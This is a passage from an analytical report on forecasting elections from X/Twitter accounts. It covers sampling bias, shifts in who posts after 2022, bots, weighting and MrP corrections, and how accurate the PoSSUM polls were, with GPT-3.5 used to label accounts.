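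The most active political tweeters also differ from other users in ways that censuses don't record. In the same study, 46% of them had contributed to a political campaign in the past year, compared with 21% of other users, and 53% discussed politics with other people every week, compared with 33%.

People who post about politics also tend to be strong partisans. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2026) used the American National Election Study, which asks people to rate each party from 0 to 100. The further apart someone's two ratings were, the more often they posted about politics. Posting fell between 2020 and 2024 at every level of partisanship, but its link with partisanship grew stronger. People with mixed feelings about both parties posted least, which fits Joseph and colleagues' finding that undecided voters almost never show up as undecided in their tweets.

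### What the search terms select

A search for candidates' names finds only some of the people who post about politics. In 2019, Pew Research Center counted a tweet as political only if it mentioned national politicians, parties, institutions or activities such as voting. For its 2022 study, Pew also counted social issues and current events, and used a program trained on tweets that people had labelled. It classified 33% of tweets as political, a larger share than under the old definition. Searching for "Trump" and "Harris" is closer to the 2019 definition, and will miss a voter whose only political tweets are complaints about the local hospital.

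Retweets cause another problem. In the 2022 study, 44% of retweets were classified as political, compared with only 8% of original tweets. According to a passage from Pew Research Center quoted on SharperIron (2022), a Christian website, 62% of political tweets were retweets with no added text. A forecaster who removes retweets therefore loses most of the political material, but if they are kept, the model labels words that the account's owner did not write.

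According to the same passage, Republicans and Democrats both mention the other party more often than their own. If the two sides post equally often, most tweets that name a party come from its opponents. This undermines one explanation for the early success in Germany, that people write most about the party they support.

Searching profiles instead of tweets introduces a different bias. The Washington Times (2022) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 6% of American Twitter users had explicitly political language in their profiles, with a rate of 7% among Democrats and 2% among Republicans. If a researcher started with equal numbers from both parties and kept only people with such profiles, 78% of the sample would be Democrats.

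Yang, Hui and Menczer, in *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations*, showed how much the sampling method matters even after the search is complete. They used 143 hashtags to collect about 60 million tweets by 3.5 million accounts around the 2018 American midterms. From these they formed three groups of 8,092 accounts each:

- **By account.** They picked accounts at random, so each had the same chance of selection.
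- **By tweet.** They picked tweets at random and took the accounts behind them, so an account with 200 tweets was 200 times as likely to enter as an account with one.
- **Voters.** They looked for people who had used the hashtag #ivoted on election day and attached a picture showing that they had voted.

More than 65% of the accounts in the by-tweet group had posted over a hundred political tweets, compared with 12% or fewer in the other groups. Judging by hashtags and links, the by-tweet group leaned conservative, the by-account group was roughly balanced, and the voters leaned left. A researcher using this one collection could therefore have described Twitter as conservative, balanced or liberal, depending on which group they studied.

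None of the three groups represents the electorate. The voters at least leaned the same way as the electorate, which gave the Democrats a win of almost nine points in that year's national House vote. But people who post a photograph of their "I Voted" sticker are unusual too, and the researchers acknowledge that age and attitudes to privacy could bias this group.

State forecasts also require researchers to know where each person lives. Few tweets have a precise location, so most researchers rely on what users write in their profiles. Users who leave the location field blank or enter something unusable, such as "the moon", are left out. In November 2025, MediaPost reported a change to X's location service that added information to a page called "About This Account". This information could help researchers remove foreign accounts, but knowing that someone is in the United States isn't enough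 to identify their state.

### How the users changed after 2022

The share of American adults who use Twitter has hardly changed since Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. It was 23% in 2021 and 21% in 2025, a difference that could be sampling error. But many of the users are different people. According to *10 facts About Americans and Twitter* (2022), 32% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans used it before the sale. Hart, in *Okay, which of you are still using Facebook?*, reports that by 2025 19% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans did. If the two parties had equal numbers of supporters, the Republican share of users from the two parties would have risen from 35% to 56%.

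The change among people who post is larger. Törnberg estimated how often each respondent to the American National Election Study posted about politics, then added up the posts by how people had voted. In 2020, Democratic voters' share of the posts was about 56 points larger than Republican voters' share. By 2024, the gap had swung by about 73 points, giving Republicans a modest lead. The volume of posts fell by almost half, mainly because Democrats and non-voters posted much less, while Republicans kept posting at about the same rate. Users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024, so many Democrats were evidently reading X without posting.

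These estimates are rough because respondents described their own posting in broad categories such as "multiple times per day", and because so few people post about politics that a small number of them can move the result. Still, the swing is large enough that a forecaster who measured Twitter's bias in 2020 and subtracted it four years later could have misjudged the electorate. The table gives the leads in percentage points.

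| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in the national vote | Democrats by 4.5 | Republicans by 1.5 |
| Lead among posts | Democrats by 56 | Republicans by 17 |
| Bias of the posts | 51.5 towards Democrats | 15.5 towards Republicans |
| Lead after subtracting the 2020 bias | Democrats by 4.5 | Republicans by 68.5 |

The correction is perfect in 2020 by construction. In 2024 it moves the estimate in the wrong direction and increases the error from 15.5 points to 67. Few forecasters would use such a crude correction, and weights recalculated for each sample avoid this particular mistake. But a statistical model trained on past elections to predict votes from tweets could make the same error less obviously.

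Even the direction of the bias before Twitter's sale depends on how researchers measured it. Yang, Hui and Menczer found that the most active accounts in 2018 were disproportionately conservative, whereas the 2020 posts in Törnberg's study were overwhelmingly Democratic. The election study covers only American citizens who answer surveys, while a hashtag search also picks up bots and foreigners and over-represents people who use hashtags. A forecaster therefore cannot simply apply a correction based on a survey to collected tweets.

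### Departures, ranking and prices

Some Democrats moved to other networks. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) records 13.5 million new profiles on Bluesky, a rival to X, and mentions a wave of people leaving X after the November 2024 election. According to *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025), the links that users shared suggest that Bluesky leans liberal, as Twitter did before Musk bought it. Hart reports that 8% of Democrats and 1% of Republicans use Bluesky.

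The people who moved also seem to have tweeted about different subjects. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) tracked 206,898 academics on Twitter. Those who had posted about affirmative action or artificial intelligence were more likely than similar colleagues to join Bluesky, and those who had posted about economic growth were less likely to. Academics lean left and are a small part of X, so this is only weak evidence about other users. Bluesky, used by 4% of American adults, is also too small to account for most of the change, and Democrats who stayed on X but stopped posting probably account for more of it.

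The shift also occurred outside the United States. Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings 2025 Digital News Report* (2025) found that X's right-leaning audience in the United Kingdom had almost doubled since Musk's changes, while its progressive audience had halved. Across 12 countries, the right was level with the left or slightly ahead. A British forecaster who still corrects for the Labour lean of 2015 may therefore be correcting for a bias that no longer exists.

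X's ranking algorithm, which decides which tweets users see first, may have contributed. The Reuters Institute cites several studies in which the algorithm promoted right-leaning opinions, including Musk's own. Tweets that more people see tend to attract more retweets and replies, so a change in ranking can raise one side's totals even if nobody changes their vote. The ranking could also affect which topics trend, and therefore which people Cerina's polls find.

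X may also feel more welcoming to Republicans than to Democrats. Among people who posted about politics there in 2024, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats said a major reason they did so was that their views were welcome. Democrats were also far more likely than Republicans to call harassment a major problem on X (48% against 15%). This suggests that liberals may now be keeping quiet, the reverse of what Joseph and colleagues suspected in 2020. But the evidence is mixed, because 86% of Democratic users said that people feel free to express political views on X, almost as many as the 89% of Republican users who said so.

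The price of data makes these changes harder to study. Yang, Hui and Menczer collected their 60 million tweets for free. At the price Cerina paid in 2024, the same collection would cost $600,000. A researcher with an ordinary budget has to buy a much smaller sample and can seldom afford a second one to check whether different search terms would change the result.

### Automated and coordinated accounts

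Some accounts in these datasets are bots rather than voters. A bot is an account that software controls, wholly or partly. Cerina and Duch cite a figure of 9% to 15% for Twitter as a whole, but the share can be higher among accounts found through political searches. Yang, Hui and Menczer describe a study of the 2018 midterms whose researchers discarded about 20% of the accounts that had tweeted #ivoted, because a detection program scored them as likely bots. Such programs make mistakes, so some of the discarded accounts may have belonged to real people.

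How a researcher draws the sample affects how many bots it contains. Yang, Hui and Menczer scored each account from 0 to 1 on how much it behaved like a bot. Scores were lowest among the voters with photographs and tended to be higher in the by-tweet group. Accounts in that group also retweeted more bot-like accounts, so removing the bots would still leave some of their messages in the data as retweets by people.

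Other signs of fake accounts were more common in different groups. The by-tweet accounts were more likely to have deleted a hundred or more tweets at once, which can be a way to hide evidence. But by January 2019, the by-account group had the largest share of accounts that were no longer accessible, mostly because Twitter had suspended them. Removing suspended accounts would have produced a different sample from removing accounts with high bot scores.

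Organised groups of people are even harder to filter out, because each account may have a real owner. For example, enthusiastic party members could have posted the many positive hashtags about the AfD in 2013. A bot detector would correctly classify their accounts as human, but their tweets would still distort a count.

Language models weaken several of the usual clues that an account is a bot. Bot accounts have tended to be recently created, with suspicious profiles, very large numbers of tweets and few original posts. A language model can write a believable profile and any number of original posts, and an operator can spread the posts over many accounts that each post only occasionally. PoSSUM's filter usually has only the profile and one tweet, which provide little evidence for detecting such a fake. The estimates of 9% to 15% are too old to show how common these accounts are now.

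A small share of automated accounts could skew the estimate in a close race. Suppose real posters divide evenly between two candidates, 10% of all accounts are automated, and 90% of the automated accounts support A. Counting each account once gives A 54%. If the automated accounts also post five times as often as people do, counting tweets gives A 64%. Counting accounts limits the influence of a bot that posts all day, but an operator can produce the same effect by running five times as many accounts.

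## Whether weighting can repair the sample

Weighting can reduce the selection bias in a sample of X accounts, as it does in polls, but it removes only the bias associated with characteristics the forecaster knows.

### How a small bias defeats a large sample

Three quantities determine the error of any sample average, as Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed:

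error = correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × standard deviation

Here f is the share of the population in the sample. The standard deviation measures how much opinions differ, and is about 0.5 when the opinion is support for a candidate in a close race. The correlation is between being in the sample and supporting the candidate. It is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to be in the sample, and positive if supporters are more likely to be. The formula holds exactly for every sample, random or not, as long as the recorded opinions are correct.

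Suppose a forecaster has one million X accounts from a country of 230 million adults, and the correlation is 0.005. Then f is 1/230 and the middle term is √229, or about 15.1. The error is 0.005 × 15.1 × 0.5, or about 3.8 percentage points, which is typical of a random sample of about 175 people. But the usual formula gives a margin of error of ±0.1 points for a sample of a million, so a forecaster who relied on it would be almost certain of a wrong answer. Meng calls this the big data paradox, and the false confidence grows with the size of the sample.

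Even a correlation of 0.005 distorts this sample of one million accounts. If the country divides evenly, a correlation of this size means that the sample contains about 538,000 of the candidate's supporters and 462,000 other people. The correlation could not exceed 0.066 even if every account supported the same candidate, and random selection would typically keep it below 0.0001.

Adding another million accounts of the same kind would leave the sample at 53.8% support, because the correlation would rise to about 0.007, offsetting the fall in the middle term. The correlation therefore depends on the size of the sample as well as on who uses the platform.

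Meng's figure of 0.005 comes from a large online survey of the 2016 American election. Among 35,829 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters, the correlation between supporting Trump and taking part in the survey averaged about −0.005 across the states, meaning his voters were less likely to take part. For Clinton, the correlation was close to zero. The figure is only an illustration for X, where nobody knows the correlation before the votes are counted. It can't be calculated from the sample alone, because the sample has no information about the people outside it.

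Meng suggests using correlations from past elections as a guide. That is risky on X because the people who post about politics there went from strongly Democratic to modestly Republican between 2020 and 2024.

### A test with vaccinations

Covid vaccination provided an unusually good test of weighting because official records showed how many people had received a dose. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these records with three online surveys of American adults whose results had already been weighted.

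| Survey | Responses per wave | Main weighting variables | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 | Age, sex, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 | Age, sex, state, education, race | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 | Age, sex, education, race, region, income, and in some waves party | 4.2 points |

By the end of May, the Facebook survey estimated that 70% of adults were vaccinated, compared with the official figure of 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021). In April, its 250,000 weekly responses were no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The official records had some errors, but even if they were off by 5%, the Facebook survey would still have been at least 14 points too high.

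The Facebook survey did not weight by education. People without a college degree were under-represented by nearly 20 points, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But this cannot fully explain the surveys' errors, because the Household Pulse weighted by both education and race and was still off by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that both surveys also had the wrong mix of party supporters.

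The smallest survey did best, probably because of how it found people. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from randomly chosen addresses and, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, gave a tablet and an internet connection to people who had none. Its respondents matched the population's education levels even before weighting.

The big surveys could not measure change reliably either. Their errors were only a few points in January but grew during the vaccination campaign, so the surveys overstated the rise in uptake. They also ranked the states badly in March, though much better in May.

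These surveys asked people directly, so they had none of the labelling errors a language model makes. A forecaster who weights X accounts by age, sex and state has no reason to expect a better result than the Facebook survey's. The main advantage of forecasting an election is that the forecaster can also weight by past vote.

### Weighting by group

Post-stratification is the simplest way to weight a sample. The forecaster divides the sample into groups, measures support in each, and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the electorate.

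In the made-up election described at the start, 48% of voters support candidate A, but 52% of the accounts that post do. Suppose the difference is due to age. Voters under 45 make up 40% of the electorate, and 60% of them support A, compared with 40% of older voters. Of 1,000 accounts that post on X, 600 belong to the younger group. If the account holders in each group vote like the rest of that group, A has 360 younger and 160 older supporters, or 52% of the total. Post-stratification gives 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40%, or 48%, which matches the electorate and removes the four points of selection bias that human coding could not.

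Weighting works only if the people in each group who post hold the same opinions as those who do not. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability, because it lets them ignore how people entered the sample. The table shows two ways it could fail. In every row, 60% of younger voters and 40% of older voters support A.

| Who posts | Younger accounts for A | Older accounts for A | Unweighted | Weighted |
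|---|---|---|---|---|
| People typical of their age group | 360 of 600 (60%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 52% | 48.0% |
| People somewhat unlike their age group | 330 of 600 (55%) | 190 of 400 (47.5%) | 52% | 50.5% |
| People very unlike their age group | 300 of 600 (50%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 52% | 53.0% |

Weighting removes only part of the error in the second row and makes the estimate worse in the third. The forecaster cannot tell from the sample which row applies, because the true support in each group is unknown.

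Weighting assumes that Twitter users hold similar opinions to non-users in the same demographic group. Mellon and Prosser's comparison of British users and non-users suggests that this is reasonable for people who merely have an account. It is less plausible for the strong partisans who post about politics.

Weighting can also increase the error, because uneven weights increase the middle term in Meng's more general version of the formula. If the weights vary so much that their standard deviation equals their average, the term grows by about 41%. The weights then have to reduce the correlation by at least 29% before the error gets smaller.

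### Early census corrections

Some of the first attempts to correct a Twitter forecast used census data much more crudely. For *A sentiment analysis of Singapore Presidential Election 2011 using Twitter data*, Choy, Cheong and colleagues (2011) collected 16,616 tweets about the four candidates. The candidates were officially non-partisan, but the researchers assigned two to the governing party's camp and two to the opposition's.

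They first estimated how each age group divided between the camps. No polls were available, so they assumed that support for the governing party rose steadily with age and averaged 60%, roughly its share in the general election three months earlier. The researchers acknowledged that many patterns would fit those assumptions. The one they used rises from 43% among people in their early twenties to 94% among those over 85. They then used the sentiment of the tweets to divide each camp between its two candidates.

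The researchers also had figures for computer and social media use in each age group. They calculated support separately for people on social media, other computer users and people who were offline, then added the results. But they applied the same Twitter split to all three groups, so the usage figures cancel out. In effect, each candidate's forecast is the camp's share of the vote multiplied by the candidate's share of the camp's sentiment on Twitter.

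| Candidate | Camp | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Tan | Governing party | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| Tan Cheng Bock | Governing party | 29.7% | 34.9% |
| Tan Jee Say | Opposition | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Tan Kin Lian | Opposition | 17.1% | 4.9% |

The forecast correctly put the first two candidates almost level, but it picked the wrong winner. Its average error was 6.1 points. Dividing each camp's vote equally among its candidates would have given an error of about 8 points, so the tweets improved the forecast somewhat. The largest error was for Tan Kin Lian, a former member of the governing party whom the researchers had placed with the opposition.

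Choy, Cheong and colleagues tried again in *US Presidential Election 2012 Prediction using Census Corrected Twitter Model* (2012), with 7.5 million tweets about Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. This time the internet figures affected the forecast, because the researchers assumed that people offline would vote as their state had before. One version applied the sentiment on Twitter to all internet users, while the other applied it only to Twitter users and used the state's past vote for everyone else.

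The second version predicted the states better, with an average error of 2.60 points. Repeating the previous result would have given an error of 2.75 points, so using seven and a half million tweets reduced the error by 0.15 points. The small gain is unsurprising, since the method kept most of each state's previous result. For example, it lowered Obama's share in California from 62.3% to 60.0%, while the actual figure was 58.4%.

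Choy and colleagues say they sent their forecast to five independent observers before the result. Neither version checked whether the people tweeting were typical of Twitter users, let alone of the electorate. The researchers also counted tweets from abroad and assumed that organised campaigns on the two sides would cancel out.

### MrP and the Xbox survey

Ignorability becomes more plausible as the groups get narrower. Young people who post may differ from other young people, but among young women in Ohio who have a degree and voted for Biden, those who post probably differ less from the rest. However, narrower groups also contain fewer people from the sample. For the 2020 election, Cerina and Duch divided American adults by state, sex, ethnicity, age, education, income and past vote, which gave almost 118,000 groups. Their larger sample had 30,154 accounts, so at least 87,000 groups had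 none.

Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MrP), which Cerina also used in 2024, fills these gaps with a statistical model. The model predicts a person's vote from all these characteristics, so it can produce an estimate even for a group with nobody in the sample.

The "multilevel" part determines how much the model trusts a small group. A simplified formula shows the principle:

estimate = (n × group's own average + k × average of similar groups) / (n + k)

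Here n is the number of people in the group and k determines how much weight similar groups get. Suppose three of the four people in a group support A (75%), similar groups average 45%, and k is 20. The estimate is then 50%. With 400 people in the group and the same 75% support, it would be 73.6%.

Cerina and Duch's model also estimates opinion in each state and age group partly from data on neighbouring states and adjacent age groups. It includes facts about each state, such as its election results in 2012 and 2016 and its share of evangelical Christians. These facts help most in states with few accounts, but they also mean that some of the difference between two states' final estimates comes from sources other than tweets.

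The best-known success of MrP with a very unrepresentative sample is a survey of people using the Xbox, Microsoft's games console. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues asked them, through the console's gaming service, how they would vote in the 2012 American election. About 93% of respondents were men and about two thirds were under 30, but after MrP the estimates were in line with those of leading polls.

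The Xbox survey shows that MrP can repair a badly skewed sample, but its respondents told Wang's team how they would vote, as well as their age, sex, education, party and past vote. For X accounts, a language model has to infer nearly all of this. Cerina and Duch attribute earlier successes like the Xbox survey to good data, large samples or both, and doubt that ordinary MrP can fully correct a sample from social media.

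MrP also requires the number of people in each group. The American census supplies most of these figures, but it does not record how people voted, so Cerina and Duch had to estimate past votes within each group. The resulting group sizes can be fractions of a person, such as 0.06 for Asian women over 65 in Wyoming with a degree and a household income of $50,000 to $75,000 who did not vote in 2016. Cerina and Duch warn that most countries lack recent public data detailed enough for this, which may be one of the greatest limits on using the method elsewhere.

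### Taking the national level from the polls

MrP still assumes ignorability. If supporters of one party are more likely to post than others in the same group, every group's estimate will lean towards that party, and so will the average. Cerina and Duch expect this on social media because people often choose a platform for its politics. Their example is Gab, which attracted right-wing users.

They therefore add a correction that the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng published in 2001. It uses odds, meaning the share of people who support a party divided by the share who don't. Suppose that a fraction a of the party's supporters enter the sample, and a fraction b of everyone else. In a group where the true share of supporters is p, the odds in the sample are:

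(a × p) / (b × (1 − p)) = (a / b) × true odds

Selection therefore multiplies the odds by a / b, which adds log(a / b) to the log-odds of every group. The forecaster can subtract this amount, called the offset, to recover the true figures.

Nobody knows a or b, but their ratio equals the party's odds in the whole sample divided by its odds in the population. If 60% of the sampled accounts back the party, the sample odds are 60 / 40, or 1.5. Cerina and Duch take the population odds from conventional polls. If the polls put the party at 51%, those odds are 51 / 49, or about 1.04. The ratio is then about 1.44, and the offset is its natural logarithm, about 0.37.

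In a model with no other terms, the correction returns exactly 51%. The log-odds of 60% are 0.405, and subtracting the unrounded offset of 0.365 leaves 0.040, the log-odds of 51%. The correction would return 51% from any sample, because the offset changes with the sample and would be larger if, say, 80% of the accounts backed the party. If the party then won 48% of the vote, the forecast would be three points too high, however representative the accounts were.

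The differences between groups still come from the tweets. Suppose half the accounts belong to men, and 65% of the men and 55% of the women support the party. The correction lowers these figures to about 56% and 46%, so the gap stays at about 10 points.

The full model takes its national level mainly from the polls, for which Cerina and Duch used the average of FiveThirtyEight's national estimates over the campaign. Its national estimate can still differ from the polls because the model also adjusts for who is in each group. Cerina and Duch found that the correction did not remove all of the bias against Republicans in their 2020 data.

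The paper presents the method as a way to estimate opinion in small areas when national figures already exist, and argues that national polls have stayed accurate over time despite occasional misses. According to the paper, anyone who leaves out the correction to produce an independent national estimate does so at "their own peril".

### What the simulations show

Cerina and Duch tested the correction on 150 simulated populations of one million people, each divided into 51 areas. The people chose between three options, and supporters of some options were more likely than others to be missing from the sample. The next table compares MrP estimates from these samples with those from random samples.

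| Difference from random sampling | MrP without the correction | MrP with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 9.3 points more | 1.5 points more |
| Typical error (RMSE) | 8.4 points more | 2.8 points more |
| Correlation with true shares | 0.088 lower | 0.079 lower |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 44.5 points lower | 15.0 points lower |

The correction removed most of the bias but hardly improved the correlation, because it moves all the areas in the same direction. An area that ranked too high before the correction usually still ranks too high afterwards.

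The intervals remained too narrow, and coverage fell as the selected samples grew. Meng's paradox predicts this decline, because a larger sample narrows the interval around an estimate that is still slightly wrong. Cerina and Duch found that increasing the sample beyond 10,000 barely improved accuracy and made coverage worse.

In the simulation, bias and typical error stayed close to those of random sampling until about 70% of a party's supporters were missing from the platform. But the simulated selection was of the kind the correction was designed for, although its strength varied somewhat between groups. The correction also used the true overall share for each option, which a real forecaster has to estimate from polls. Everyone's age, state and vote were known without error, whereas on X a model infers them.

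### When a model guesses the weighting variables

Weighting by past vote can fail if the language model infers people's past votes from what they say now.

Suppose that A's party and its opponent each won half of the vote last time. This time, 88% of the people who voted for the party support A, as do 8% of those who voted for its opponent, so A's true support is 48%. A sample of 1,000 X accounts contains 600 people who voted for the party last time, which puts A's support in the sample at 56% before weighting. The table shows what happens when the model labels everyone's current vote correctly but labels some of the people who switched sides as having voted the same way last time.

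| Past-vote labels | A's support among "former voters" of A's party | A's support among "former voters" of the opponent | Weighted share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 528 of 600 (88.0%) | 32 of 400 (8.0%) | 48.0% |
| Wrong for half the switchers | 544 of 580 (93.8%) | 16 of 420 (3.8%) | 48.8% |
| Wrong for all the switchers | 560 of 560 (100%) | 0 of 440 (0%) | 50.0% |

In the last row, the forecast repeats the previous election, and it would do so however many people had changed sides, because the model no longer detects any switchers. The estimate would therefore contain no information about the current campaign. It would still look reasonable, since most elections resemble the last one, and it would be much closer to the actual result than the unweighted 56%.

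Nobody has measured how often this happens with X accounts. The last of Cerina's 2024 polls got the direction of change since 2020 right for nearly every group, so it did not happen completely in those polls, but a partial version would be harder to notice. The model fills in both votes from the same tweets, and few people say on X how they voted four years earlier.

Small groups have a different problem because accounts wrongly assigned to them can outnumber their real members. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the electorate but only 5 of 1,000 accounts, and the model wrongly assigns just 1% of the other accounts to it. That adds about 10 accounts, so two thirds of the accounts labelled as the group's belong to people outside it. Weighting then gives each of the 15 accounts a weight of more than three. Meng makes the similar point that weights in general are most sensitive to mistakes about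 the people least likely to be in the sample.

Cerina and Duch accept that their method works only if the model can infer these characteristics with little error. The method also requires a slightly different condition from the usual one, that people to whom the model assigns the same characteristics vote like the people who really have them. Labelling errors can break this condition even if posters and non-posters of the same kind agree perfectly.

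Cerina and Duch did not correct the model's labels for their 2020 estimates. For future work, they suggest treating each language model like a polling company with a known lean. Researchers would obtain the true characteristics of some accounts' owners, measure how far each model's labels were off, and adjust accordingly. They concede that every new characteristic, prompt or model might need its own correction, and each correction would require people's true answers.

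## How much the forecasts owe to the tweets

Estimates from X accounts also draw on past election results, census figures and sometimes polls. If such an estimate comes close to the election result, the tweets may have contributed little, because the other data might have produced an equally accurate estimate without them. We can test this by comparing the estimates with forecasts that use no tweets.

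### The 2020 estimates

Cerina and Duch posted the first version of their study of the 2020 election in September 2023, almost three years after the vote, so it reconstructs a known result. They measured the error in each state's margin (the Republican share minus the Democratic share) and summarised these errors as a root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large misses more weight. Errors in the margin are roughly twice as large as errors in one party's share.

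The table gives errors in percentage points. The uniform swing adds the same national change to every state's 2016 margin. Some states moved more than the country and others less, and the last two columns show how much of that variation each estimate explained. The figures for repeating the 2016 margins come from the official state results.

| Estimate | RMSE | Average lean | Variation explained, Democratic vote | Variation explained, Republican vote |
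|---|---|---|---|---|
| X accounts, GPT-3.5, ten tweets | 6 | 5 to Democrats | 22% | 42% or 45% |
| X accounts, GPT-3.5, five tweets | 10 | 9 to Democrats | 18% | 22% |
| X accounts, human labels | 11 | 9 to Democrats | 13% | 8% |
| Crowd workers' own votes | 9 | 0 | 1% | 30% |
| American National Election Study | 3 | 0 | 61% | 56% |
| The same survey, unadjusted | 17 | 8 to Democrats | not given | not given |
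| FiveThirtyEight | 5 | 4 to Democrats | 62% | 61% |
| Uniform swing | 3 | 1 to Republicans | 0% | 0% |
| Repeating 2016 | about 4 | about 3 to Republicans | 0% | 0% |

With ten tweets per account, the forecasts' error was within a point of FiveThirtyEight's, and Cerina and Duch describe the two as on par. Cerina and Duch's 90% intervals were less reliable, containing the actual margin in 65% of the states, compared with 88% for FiveThirtyEight's.

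Both did worse than the uniform swing. Cerina and Duch point out that this method relied on the true national swing, which nobody knows before the count. But a forecaster could have repeated the 2016 margins, which required no polls or tweets and had an error of about 4 points. The error would still have been only about 4 points if the forecaster had taken the national swing from polls that overstated the Democrats' lead by 4 points, the average lean of FiveThirtyEight's state forecasts.

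This baseline is hard to beat because most states' margins change little between presidential elections. Its use is limited, though, since repeating the 2016 results would have predicted a second victory for Trump.

Without adjustment, the academic survey's state margins had an error of 17 points. Weighting and the other information in the statistical model, such as past state results and national polls, reduced the error to 3 points. The X estimates went through the same model, so a good part of their accuracy probably comes from the model too.

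The percentages in the last two columns are the best evidence that the X estimates contained new information, because they measure variation that neither the 2016 results nor the national swing could explain. For the Republican vote, the December 2025 manuscript gives 45% in a table and 42.3% in the text. Both figures are well below FiveThirtyEight's 61% but far above zero.

The tweets may not fully explain that either, because the statistical model also used facts about each state, such as its share of graduates and its Covid deaths, which could explain why some states moved more than others. But all three X samples shared these facts, so the differences between them must come from the accounts and their labels.

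### Better labels or knowledge of the result

The sample that crowd workers labelled is especially useful for comparing labels, because 94% of its accounts were also in the ten-tweet sample that GPT-3.5 labelled. With mostly the same people and the same weighting, the error was 11 points using the workers' labels and 6 using GPT-3.5's.

Cerina and Duch conclude that GPT-3.5 labelled the accounts better than the workers did. They describe the workers' task as long and tiring, because each worker had to read several tweets, answer many questions about the author and then complete a survey about their own vote. But the workers did this in October and November 2020, while GPT-3.5's training data extended well past the election. Its labels may have been better partly because that data included the result.

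The results from the five-tweet sample weaken this objection somewhat. GPT-3.5 labelled those accounts too, yet the error was 10 points. If the model had only been reproducing what it had learned about the election, having less text per account should not have made the forecast worse. This suggests that GPT-3.5 needed the text, although the comparison is imperfect because the five-tweet sample had almost seven times as many accounts and included many people who posted less.

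The estimates also followed the campaign to some extent. Over the last 30 days, the ten-tweet estimates of the Democratic vote had a correlation of 0.83 with FiveThirtyEight's polling average, but the correlation for the Republican vote was only 0.2. The correction for the national level could not have supplied the daily trend in the Democratic estimates, because it used one average for the whole campaign. However, the statistical model also included the president's daily approval rating, which comes from polls. The approval rating cannot be the whole explanation, because the human-labelled sample had the same daily information and showed a false decline in the Republican margin.

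The forecasts were relatively successful on turnout. The five-tweet estimates of state turnout had a correlation of 0.73 with the official figures, higher than that of the academic survey's estimates.

### The final poll of 2024

The 2024 polls are a stronger test, because the language model's training data could not have included the result. In September, Cerina and Duch had Harris narrowly ahead in the national vote but gave 301 electoral votes to Trump, who won 312.

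For the final poll, Cerina collected 1,056 accounts between 17 and 26 October. The poll gave Trump a 65% chance of winning and predicted the right winner in Washington DC and every state except Nevada.

A forecast that repeated the 2020 map would have got six states wrong: Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Biden had won all six by less than three points, so a small national swing to Trump was enough to flip them. PoSSUM estimated this swing at 2.5 points in the margin, and the true figure was 5.9. The next table shows the results of ignoring the poll's state estimates and adding its national swing to each state's 2020 margin. The last two rows are calculations from the official results.

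| Forecast | States right | RMSE, all states | RMSE, seven swing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoSSUM's final poll | 50 of 51 | 7.3 | about 3 |
| Repeating 2020 | 45 of 51 | about 5 | about 4 |
| 2020 plus PoSSUM's national swing | 50 of 51 | about 3 | about 2 |

PoSSUM picked more winners than the old map and was more accurate in the swing states, but it was less accurate across all the states. The simple combination in the last row picked as many winners as PoSSUM with less than half the error. By this comparison, the poll's most useful result was its estimate of the national swing, and its state estimates made the forecast worse.

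Conventional polls could have provided that number too. Any swing to Trump between about 2.8 and 7.1 points, added to the 2020 map, gives the right winner in all 51 states. The final national polls showed a nearly tied race, which implied a swing of roughly 3 to 5 points.

Cerina attributes most of the 7.3-point error to what he calls attenuation bias. With only about 20 accounts per state, the statistical model pulls unusual states towards the average. A state that one candidate wins by 40 points might appear as a 30-point win. The bias rarely changes the predicted winner. Cerina had added a term to the model to reduce it.

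The poll's 90% uncertainty intervals were also too narrow. They contained 61% of the results, although among the swing states only Arizona's result fell outside its interval. The estimates ranked all the states by margin almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97), but the 2020 margins would also have ranked them very well. Among the seven swing states, where the 2020 results help least, the correlation was negative. This is only weak evidence against the method, because those seven margins were all within six points of one another.

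### Voters who changed sides

A good poll should show which groups have moved since the last election. The table compares PoSSUM's estimates of the shift towards Trump with YouGov's. The polling average leaves out PoSSUM, and the first row gives the official result instead of an average.

| Group | PoSSUM | YouGov | Result or polling average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.5 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Men | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
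| Women | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Black voters | 8.7 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Hispanic voters | 1.1 | 13.9 | 18.9 |
| Voters over 65 | 0.0 | 5.2 | −3.0 |
| Graduates | 3.5 | not given | 13.5 |

PoSSUM almost exactly matched the polls on Black voters, and Cerina credits this for its correct predictions in Georgia and North Carolina. YouGov detected hardly any shift in this group. But PoSSUM missed the shift among Hispanic voters by 17.8 points, and Cerina thinks this contributed to its errors in Nevada and Arizona.

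He suggests that the language model relied on stereotypes. It may have classified Hispanic people who supported Trump as white, because it tended to associate being in a minority with not supporting Republicans. The Hispanic group would then lose the people who had changed sides. The effect on the national total would be smaller, since those people would still be in the sample as white Trump voters.

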